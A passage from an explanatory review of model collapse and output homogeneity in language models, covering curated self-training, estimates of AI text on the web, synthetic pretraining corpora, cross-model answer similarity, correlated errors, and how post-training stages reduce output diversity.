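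They also tested curation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. In each round, their model generated 50,000 pictures, and they used rewards from an image classifier to choose 2,500 to keep. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes dominated the output within ten rounds, as expected.

They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class at all. The proportions of the ten kinds of object still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier's confidence depends partly on the kind of object. An automatic judge meant to reward only clear pictures can therefore affect which subjects remain in the data. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

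Ferbach and colleagues show that repeated curation has the same effect as one round of preference tuning with a weaker penalty for departing from the original model. Their theorem assumes a single model and a fixed set of honest preferences. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) extends the analysis to several models that train on one another's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds hostile users.

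### When choosers disagree

Real users don't all like the same things. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, consider two sets of preferences, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. If a share $q$ of the picks follows the first set, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left(q\,\frac{w_1(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w_1]}+(1-q)\,\frac{w_2(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w_2]}\right).$$

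Under certain conditions, the model provably keeps producing both groups' favourites, even with no real data. Each favourite's share of the output is then close to the share of picks made by the group that prefers it.

One condition is that each group must like its own favourite much better than the other group's. Suppose the first group makes 70% of the picks, and each group gives its own favourite a weight of 100 and the other group's a weight of 1. The update then settles with the first group's favourite at 70%. With weights of 10 and 1, it settles at 74%. With weights of 2 and 1, it goes to 100%, and the second group's favourite disappears even though that group makes 30% of the picks.

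This happens because the second group's support is too weak to offset the first group's choices. Once the second favourite is rare, picks by the first group halve its probability and picks by the second group double it. On average, its probability is multiplied by 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2, or 0.95, so it loses about 5% of its share every round. Many real disagreements about style or tone could be this mild, in which case varied preferences alone wouldn't keep the minority's choice from disappearing.

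Falahati and colleagues also show that, in an idealised case where the groups' preferences are completely separate, the final mixture is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of fair compromise in game theory. But the model reaches this compromise by alternating between the groups' favourites, and it can lose outputs that suit both groups fairly well. If two equally large groups give their own favourite a weight of 10 and the other group's a weight of 1, the share of a third output that both groups give a weight of 5 shrinks each round until the output disappears.

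## How much machine text reaches real training data, and what it has done so far

Researchers running laboratory experiments decide exactly how much model output goes into each training set, but developers who train on the public web have less control. *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (Axios, 2025) cites a 2022 Europol report which estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Recent measurements are lower and range from 10% to 74%, largely because they count different things.

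### What the estimates count

The lowest figure comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages crawled in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 24% of pages crawled in August 2026 across all languages, and 33% of those in English. Both studies sampled Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data, so they counted old pages as well as new ones.

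Other studies count only new material. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Graphite, a marketing agency, estimates in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that AI writes about 50% of new articles. Law (2025) reports the highest share in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, using a detector built by his employer, Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools.

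| Study | Sample | What counts | Share | Detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% | About 1% false alarms, not corrected |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019 to August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited text | 24% in August 2026 | Corrected for false alarms and misses |
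| Dolezal and colleagues | English websites first archived between August 2022 and May 2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted text in the longest paragraph | 35% by mid-2025 | Detector chosen after the team's own tests |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles, 2020 to March 2026 | Mostly AI-generated text | 50% since early 2025 | Under 2% false alarms, under 2% misses on average |
| Law | 900,000 new English pages, April 2025 | Any AI-generated text | 74% | No rates given |

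Law's figure is so high because it includes pages with only a little AI text. In his sample, 2.5% of the pages were entirely AI-generated and 71.7% were mixed. His breakdown suggests that AI wrote more than 40% of the text on about 38% of the pages, which is close to Dolezal and colleagues' result for roughly the same period. Ahrefs also took only one page from each website, so a small business's site counted as much as a national newspaper's. That probably raised the figure too, because Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected 90% of websites, but on only 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most connected. On .edu and .gov sites, the share was about 6%.

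Graphite's low miss rates come from an easy test, in which three current models wrote articles from short summaries and nobody edited the results. Detectors may miss machine text more often when people have revised it.

Pew's 10% is lower than the other figures partly because it includes old pages. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew cautions that dated pages aren't a random subset of the web.

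### Why two teams with the same detector disagree

Including old pages can't explain the difference between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33% for English pages, since both teams sampled whole crawls. Both used Open Pangram, a free detector, although Visokay and colleagues added a second one. Visokay and colleagues argue that if a study reports only the share of pages flagged, its detector's errors carry over into that figure.

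A simple version of the correction shows how much this matters. If a detector flags a share $f$ of all pages, raises false alarms on a share $a$ of human pages, and catches a share $s$ of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is

$$\pi=\frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

Visokay and colleagues estimated Open Pangram's false alarm rate from crawls made before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in those crawls and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. On other test collections, it caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text. At these rates, six in ten flags on the mixed-language pages of August 2026 would be false alarms.

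For Pew's sample, though, the formula changes the estimate only slightly. With 10% of pages flagged, a 1% false alarm rate and the same 72% catch rate, the corrected share is about 13%. The detector would have to miss more than seven in ten AI pages for the corrected share to reach 33%.

The rest of the gap may come from how the teams prepared the text. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text, leaving out menus and similar material, and dropped pages where this text was under 500 characters. Pew used Common Crawl's ready-made text files. The teams also set different thresholds for flagging a page. So neither figure directly measures how much AI text is on the web, and the non-English estimate of 17% is less reliable still. Open Pangram caught only 36% of non-English AI text, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the validation sets covered.

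The trends in the two studies also seem to conflict. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had levelled off near 50% by early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of the whole web had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 over the previous two years. If the share of new articles stayed at 50%, the overall share would still rise as new pages joined or replaced old ones, but the rise should slow as the overall share approached 50%. The acceleration suggests that AI text is spreading to pages that aren't articles, or that people are using AI to revise older pages.

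### From web pages to training tokens

The share of new pages that contain AI text can differ from the share of AI text in training tokens, because pages vary in length and developers combine crawls from many years. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public training corpus of 15 trillion tokens made from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. If a developer gave equal weight to every crawl from January 2019 to August 2026, Visokay and colleagues' trend implies that about 6% of the pages would contain AI text, compared with 24% in the newest crawl.

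Developers also discard much of what they collect. The FineWeb team removed near-duplicates within each crawl and filtered out low-quality pages, such as those with too many repeated lines or too few lines ending in punctuation. In a test, three of these filters together removed about 22% of the tokens. For an educational version of the corpus, the team had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages and trained a classifier to imitate its ratings. They kept only the pages the classifier rated highly, which contained 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

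These filters screen for low quality, so they catch crude machine text better than fluent machine text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. A reproduction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages, and a search of more than 443 million documents in FineWeb itself found one maze page. However, Nepenthes uses a simple word-chain model, and an article from a modern chatbot should pass much more easily. A classifier that imitates a language model's ratings might even score such an article higher than a messier human one. AI text could therefore make up a larger or smaller share of the filtered tokens than of the crawled pages.

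In Amin and colleagues' averaging task, the slowdown begins once less than half of the new data is real. By that rough standard, the crawl as a whole is still safe, while new English articles are about at the boundary. But meeting the standard doesn't guarantee that rare facts survive, and a developer who relies heavily on recent articles has less margin than the web-wide average suggests.

### Synthetic data made on purpose

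Developers also add machine text to training data deliberately. One method is to have a model rephrase human web pages, for example by turning a rambling forum post into a clear explanation. Maini and colleagues found in 2024 that models learn facts better from such rewritten text than from repeated copies of the original, according to *It's All Training* (2026). According to the paper's survey of earlier work, many recent major models rely on some form of rephrasing. The rephrasing model need not be large, since researchers on a project called BeyondWeb found diminishing returns above about 3 billion parameters.

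Another method is to generate textbooks and exercises. Microsoft trained Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, mostly on synthetic textbooks, and it matched the scores of much larger models. An open project, Cosmopedia, reproduced the method. But text made from a single kind of template tends to be repetitive, and later Phi models again included selected web pages in their training data.

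In *It's All Training*, researchers from the company PleIAs and several universities trained models in a single stage, entirely on synthetic text. The text included questions, reasoning and answers, so the models needed no later tuning to follow instructions.

The corpus, called SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages. Most of it comes from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, which supplied only about 80 million tokens of source text. The researchers used examples from a leading language model to fine-tune two helper models, one to write questions and one to write answers with reasoning, and ran them over each source passage about 100 times. Prompting one large model with varied instructions had produced questions that were too alike, so they randomly chose six features of each question, including its type, difficulty, language and style. They gave the answering model the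 source passage and a similar one from elsewhere in the collection. One question in five called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that a model trained on the corpus would not learn to answer everything confidently.

A model with about 600 million parameters was trained on 158 billion tokens of this material, or roughly two passes through the corpus. It came within 4.7 points of Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, although Qwen had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The researchers also trained two otherwise identical models, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDF files. Even after extra training in how to answer questions, these two models were 16 to 17 points behind the SYNTH model on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points behind on open-ended ones. These gaps are strong evidence that format and selection matter, but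 neither of the two models was trained on a broad crawl of ordinary web pages.

Models trained on synthetic data could also score well because test questions leaked into the training text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million rephrased web documents (0.057%) shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, so verbatim leakage is an unlikely explanation. But a rephrasing model could reword a leaked question, and a search for exact sequences would miss it.

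SYNTH's weakness is knowledge outside its sources. The largest model trained on it, with 13 billion parameters, declined to describe 20% of the subjects covered by the source articles and 67% of 600 other Wikipedia subjects. Of its checkable claims, 82% were correct for the first group and 62% for the second. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses a similar number of parameters for each token, declined only 7% of the second group, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct. So a carefully made synthetic corpus can teach a model to use common knowledge efficiently while leaving out much of the rarer knowledge.

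Training on SYNTH also differs from the closed loop of the collapse experiments because people wrote the Wikipedia articles, and the leading model that supplied examples added knowledge and reasoning from its own training. More outside text helped further when the researchers adapted a SYNTH model to telecommunications. An automatic judge gave a version based only on Wikipedia 58.7 out of 100, and one that also learned from technical standards 67.8. The researchers say that using real source passages and varied tasks reduces the risk of collapse "by construction". That is plausible, but the claim is about many generations of models, and they trained only one on SYNTH.

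### Whether deployed models show signs of collapse

Leading models have kept improving while the web has filled with machine text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a capabilities index. The best score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with a general collapse, at least if collapse means a large rise in error.

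The index is much weaker evidence about the other definitions of model collapse. A correct answer gets full marks even if the model gives everyone the same one, and a benchmark may contain few questions about rare facts. Developers have also used more computing power and better training methods, which could hide damage from worse data. The lost improvement that Dohmatob and colleagues describe would not appear as a fall in the index, and nobody knows how well the same models would have done if trained on purely human data.

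A better test would compare models that differ only in the age of their training data. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight such models, known as PIT-4B, which each have 4 billion parameters and share the same design and training procedure. Each was trained on FineWeb pages crawled in a different year, from 2017 to 2024.

Su and colleagues used them to study which knowledge depends on the year of the data, not to look for collapse. They measured each model's loss on 16,239 test questions together with the correct answers, then calculated a temporal variability score for each question $i$,

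$$\mathrm{TVS}(i)=\frac{\mathrm{std}_y\,L_y(i)}{\mathrm{mean}_y\,L_y(i)},$$

where $L_y(i)$ is the average loss per token for the model from year $y$. The score ignores the direction of change. A question whose loss rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.7 over the eight years gets exactly the same score as one whose loss falls from 2.7 to 2.0, yet only the first would be a sign of decline.

The team then followed six other models through their training. Questions with high and low variability started out about equally hard, but the models ended up more accurate on the highly variable ones in 34 of 36 comparisons, by 7.3 points on average. Differences in difficulty accounted for about half of this gap. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a short training run could miss some differences between crawls from different years.

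Even a direct comparison of the eight models might find little difference. On Visokay and colleagues' trend, about 8% of the pages in the 2024 crawls contained AI text, well below the 20% that did little harm in Du and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. A more informative test would add models trained on 2025 and 2026 crawls and measure the variety of their output. It would also need questions about obscure facts from before 2017, because a newer model should do better on recent events whatever the quality of its data.

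### How people's own writing changes

Some people write with a model's help, so human text is no longer fully independent of models. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one story idea or for up to five. Readers rated the stories by people with access to five ideas as about 8% more novel than those by people who worked alone, so each writer had a reason to use the help. But the stories written with access to AI ideas were more similar to one another.

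Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), had 38 writers write essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, while those written with GPT-3 showed no significant loss of variety. The extra similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, and the words people wrote themselves stayed as varied as when they wrote alone.

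That suggests the model's own sentences caused most of the damage, at least during a single session. But people may also adapt their style to what a model offers. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), with 118 participants from India and the United States. AI suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles and increased the Americans' efficiency more than the Indians'.

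Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated and AI-assisted websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were, though similarity was low in both groups (0.070 and 0.053, where 1 means identical). Websites were also more similar overall in months with more AI text, with a correlation of 0.47. The team found no significant link between AI text and factual errors or uniformity of style, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed thought individual styles were disappearing. But with only 33 monthly samples, a correlation needs to be about 0.34 to be significant. The correlation for style was 0.24, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

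Bestvater and colleagues counted words and punctuation unusually common in model output, using only pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Words such as "delve" and "tapestry" more than doubled in frequency between 2023 and 2026. But nearly all of that increase had happened by early 2024, when the detector still flagged fewer than 4% of .com pages, so the increase may partly reflect a change in which pages carried dates. The rise in em dashes, from 5.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2024 and 2026, fits the spread of AI text better. The counts can't distinguish model-written text from text by people who have picked up models' habits. If people are picking them up, removing every model-written page would still leave some of the models' style in the training data.

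## How similar language model outputs are

Researchers measure how similar language model outputs are by giving the same request to one model many times, or to many models, and comparing the answers. The results depend on what the researchers count as the same answer and on how much people's answers to that request would differ.

### Measures of variety

Some measures count word sequences. Distinct-2, for example, divides the number of different two-word sequences in a set of texts by the total number of two-word sequences. Others count ideas. The two kinds can give opposite results, as with these invented answers to a request for a metaphor about time.

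| Answers | Different word pairs | Different ideas |
|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river." "Hours flow past like water." "We all drift downstream, minute by minute." | 13 of 13 | 1 of 3 |
| "Time is a river." "Time is a thief." "Time is a weaver." | 5 of 9 | 3 of 3 |

Anyone who counts ideas has to decide which answers are equivalent. Exact matching works for single words, but longer answers need a human or automatic judge. NoveltyBench, a benchmark from 2025, compares each answer to a question with the earlier ones and groups those that are equivalent. If $M$ answers fall into $C$ groups, the distinct score is $C/M$, as *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that one classifier used as an automatic judge matched human labels only 79% of the time.

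A plain count also ignores how often each answer comes up. The effective number of answers takes this into account. If answer $i$ has a share $p_i$, it is

$$e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i},$$

which is the perplexity of a model with exactly the right probabilities, or about 2.1 for the birds in the garden diaries. The Vendi score applies the same idea to longer texts by counting near-duplicates as little more than one text. A score near 1 means total collapse, according to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026).

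Many large studies use embeddings instead. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual score for two lists $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and usually close to 0 for unrelated texts. It is cheap to calculate for millions of pairs, but nobody can tell whether a score of 0.8 is high without knowing what other pairs of texts score.

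### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known evidence comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They selected 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then used GPT-4o to pick out the 26,070 that have many good answers, which became the Infinity-Chat dataset. About 58% are requests for creative content and 15% for brainstorming. For the main tests, they used 100 requests that people had checked.

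They tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8. Pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, scored 0.81. The researchers also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would come from one model if each had its own distinct way of answering.

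Some answers matched word for word. Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" when asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help. That match is less surprising because the two models belong to the same family. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different families, also shared whole phrases when they described the same iPhone cases.

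Jiang and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. In the bird sentence, robins and sparrows already account for 95%, so this setting would never produce a hoopoe. Their description of this sampling as "maximally aggressive" is therefore wrong. They also tried min-p, which adjusts its cut-off to the model's confidence, at a temperature of 2, and report that 81% of pairs still scored above 0.7 and 61% above 0.8. So the similarity does not depend on one sampling method, although both methods remove unlikely tokens.

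### How much of the similarity comes from the question

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) consider answers to unrelated requests too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, whoever wrote them. Using the original team's data, they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8.

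Those percentages still differ from the 61% that Jiang and colleagues found with min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some of the similarity is real, though smaller than the original comparison suggests. The percentages may not be fully comparable, because the caption to the original graph suggests that the 61% refers to average similarities for whole requests, not single pairs.

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the original paper's main illustration, in which answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When they had a language model label what each answer compared time to, the second cluster largely disappeared. In the original team's data from 43 models, 90% of the answers mentioned a river and 3% mentioned weaving. In new data from 15 models, the figures were 81% and 14%. The two-cluster description was therefore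 wrong, but one metaphor dominated even more than it implied. "Time" was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might well give the same answer. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from paid online workers but stopped because they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

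Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) do have a human baseline in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, each answered by about three different people, from OpenAssistant2, a dataset written by volunteers. 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered each prompt 50 times. The table combines their results with those of the two earlier studies. All three studies used the same embedding model but different prompts, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

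| Pair of answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| To different requests | About 0.11 |
| To the same request, from two people | 0.66 |
| To the same request, from models, with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| To the same request, from two models | 0.75 (Davey and colleagues), 0.71 to 0.82 (Jiang and colleagues) |
| To the same request, from one model twice | 0.86 (Davey and colleagues) |

People's answers cover about 85% of the distance between 0.11 and 0.75, so most of that distance has nothing to do with models. But different models' answers were still more alike than different people's, by 0.09 on average, and in 12 of the 13 languages. One model's answers were more alike than different people's by 0.20. Davey and colleagues acknowledge that this larger gap comes from an uneven comparison, because a person who answered the same question 50 times would probably repeat themselves too. They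 defend the comparison on the grounds that many people consult the same model, whereas they would otherwise hear from many different people.

The gap between one model and many people also appeared with two other embedding models and with a measure that compares only short strings of letters. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every text to 500 characters barely changed the letter-string result. The team fixed the random seed, which could cause the reuse of random numbers described earlier, but the 50 answers to a prompt can't all have received the same random draws, because they would then have been identical.

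### Models that know a language better vary less in it

The gap between one model and many people ranged from 0.08 in Basque to 0.27 in Russian. To explain the differences, Davey and colleagues measured how well each model translated English sentences into each language. When a model's translations scored one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 0.04 larger, after allowing for how many tokens the language needs, how complex its word forms are and how much text exists in it. None of those three properties reliably predicted the gap.

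The pattern holds among models within a language but not across languages. When the researchers averaged over models, they found no link between how well models translate into a language and the size of the gap, so the result does not mean that models are most uniform in the languages they know best.

Part of the pattern may come from weak models writing nonsense. The smallest Gemma models' output seemed very varied in Japanese and Basque because it had become incoherent, and incoherent texts have little in common. Removing the cases where a model often failed to answer in the right language did not weaken the pattern, but this filter can miss incoherent text in the right language. The experiment is also observational, so it can't show that teaching a model a language better makes its answers less varied.

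### One-word answers

Comparing single-word answers avoids the problems with embeddings, because two words either match or they don't. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. The models range from GPT-3.5 to releases from autumn 2026. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

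Models can default to a rare word, such as "serendipity", which is one of the rarest of the 122 words they chose. The top answer in a category got 63% on average, compared with the roughly 12% it would get if models picked from the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text.

Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 of the categories with records of what people say when asked to name members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20. This supports the findings from longer answers without relying on embeddings. The comparison may overstate the difference, though, because researchers who compile such records often ask each person for several examples, which brings out less obvious ones.

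*CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments given to both people and models, also found that a model's repeated answers varied much less than people's answers. But when researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how people's answers would be distributed, its predictions were usually closer to the human distribution than its own repeated answers were. A model can therefore predict some of the variety in human answers even when its own answers lack it.

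Unusual answers are not always better. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least conformist model in the census, and 32% of its answers came from no other model. Of 22 such answers checked by hand, 15 were valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral, but most of the rest did not belong to the category. Phi-4 also lost much of its originality when it always chose its most likely token. Sampling settings can therefore change how original a model seems, and Parikh notes that hosting companies do not all apply the requested temperature in the same way.

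### Answers that software can read

Programs that use language models often ask for answers in a structured format such as JSON, which labels each value. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) tested whether the format changes the answers. The study used 31 of the census prompts, and each of the 44 models answered every prompt four times in each format.

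The main measure is surprisal, which is

$$-\log_2 p,$$

where $p$ is the share of the other models' answers that match the one being scored. (A small correction stops unique answers from counting as infinitely surprising.) If surprisal falls by one bit, a model's answers have become twice as likely to come from the other models too. The table shows how the format affected the "Pick a word" prompt and all 31 prompts together.

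| Requested format | "Serendipity" as a share of chosen words | Change in average surprisal, all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 41% | |
| JSON | 64% | −0.22 bits |
| XML | 59% | −0.23 bits |
| YAML | 65% | −0.09 bits (not significant) |
| CSV | 52% | −0.09 bits (not significant) |
| Square brackets | 41% | +0.13 bits |

The average drop of 0.22 bits is modest, making a typical answer about 16% more likely to match the others. The drop was much larger for some models. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the most distinctive models in plain text, lost half of its 2.63 bits, while models that already gave the usual answers hardly changed. Only six of the 44 models showed a statistically significant change individually, and all six became more like the others.

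Asking for answers in JSON mainly made different models' answers more alike, while each model's own answers varied almost as much as in plain text. In 28 of the 31 categories, the most popular answer stayed the same and usually became more popular. But JSON could also lead a model to give unusual answers. In 20 attempts, Claude Fable 5 never named "cerulean" as a colour in plain text, but it did so every time in JSON.

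Forcing a model to produce valid JSON had little more effect than asking for it. Parikh suspects that training models to use software tools is part of the cause, since models usually learn to deliver answers in JSON and XML. However, the study tried only one wording for each format, so other wordings might have had different effects. Less variety does no harm when a program needs one correct value, such as a date from an invoice. It matters more when the program needs survey responses, recommendations or ideas.

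### Analogies

Scientists sometimes use analogies to carry an idea from one field to another, so a narrow range of analogies could be a practical limitation. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) gave ten models stories and sentences and asked for analogies from other subject areas. When they asked each model for ten different and creative analogies, the analogies fell into only about two subject groups. Grok-4.5 had the highest average, at 3.5 groups, and Qwen3-8B averaged fewer than two.

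The number of groups depends on how broadly one defines a subject. GPT-4o-mini did the grouping, and people who checked a tenth of the data agreed with it 95% of the time. That makes the groups credible, but it is hard to say how poor two groups out of ten is without human-written analogies for comparison.

Some models' outputs also overlapped substantially. Grok-4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72 on MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely two collections of text match. Some other pairs overlapped less. Shen and colleagues found that asking for more creative analogies increased variety but tended to reduce quality, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. More varied analogies may therefore be worse, which a measure of variety alone wouldn't reveal.

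### Whether models make the same mistakes

Models should agree on questions that have one right answer, but shared mistakes are a problem because people often use a second model to check the first. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and their agreement gives the user false confidence.

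*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. For 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, the average was 60%. Each question has three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

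Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The best models could be converging on the same misconceptions, but there are less worrying explanations. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats them all alike. Good models will also appear to make the same mistake if the official answer is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons why GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same confident wrong answer to difficult science questions.

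Shared mistakes make a second model less useful as a check, even if tempting options or flawed questions explain much of the overlap. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, shared mistakes were marked as correct, so models less accurate than the grader scored higher than they deserved. The inflation was particularly large for models from the same company as the grader. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem with voting. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer for 98% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

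Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions, which 20 models rated. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one model, three-quarters of the applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% would get none. When 20 firms used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

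Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected, so the 20% may overstate the harm. In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person, and applicants had their own preferences among firms. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found a job tended to get one they liked better, because the few whom the model favoured could choose among offers from many firms. But the firms were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters considered best. Firms did better when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection of models would have.

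## Why models give similar answers, and what restores variety

Overlapping web text, other models' answers, preference tuning, reinforcement learning and chat formats can each make answers more alike. All of them can act within a single training run, without repeatedly training new models on the output of earlier ones. The best way to isolate them is to compare a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the tuned version its developer releases.

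### Overlapping web text

Developers pretrain on much the same public web, so their base models probably assign similar probabilities to answers. The evidence for this is indirect without a clean test that compares the answers of models pretrained on shared text with those of models pretrained on separate text. Jiang and colleagues say the causes of the overlap between companies' models remain unclear because developers keep their training details private, but they suggest shared data pipelines or contamination with synthetic text as possible causes.

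In a small experiment reported in *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet for all possible answers to "Name a US state", with a probability for each. They compared these probabilities with figures from RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The gap, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for a perfect match), was 0.14 for GPT-4.1 and 0.15 for Claude. When each model simply named a state 50 times, the gaps were larger, at 0.54 and 0.76.

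Models from two companies reported similar proportions, close to those on the web, but their actual answers were much more concentrated. The reported proportions may only reflect how large or famous each state is, which a model could estimate without having retained any web frequencies. Shared text would explain why models have the same favourite answer, but not why they give it so much more often than it appears on the web.

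### Training on other models' answers

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example requests with answers, many written by other models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the effect on output diversity using Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers released several versions of the model, with a copy of each after every stage of its tuning. "Think" writes out its reasoning before it answers, "Instruct" answers directly, and "RL-Zero" skips the first two stages and goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

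The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how dissimilar the answers' embeddings were on average. They left Think's written reasoning out of the comparison. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained.

| Version | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
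| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety at the first stage, when it trained on about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from this fine-tuned Think model and trained on 2.2 million examples from a broader mix, which restored about 40% of the lost variety.

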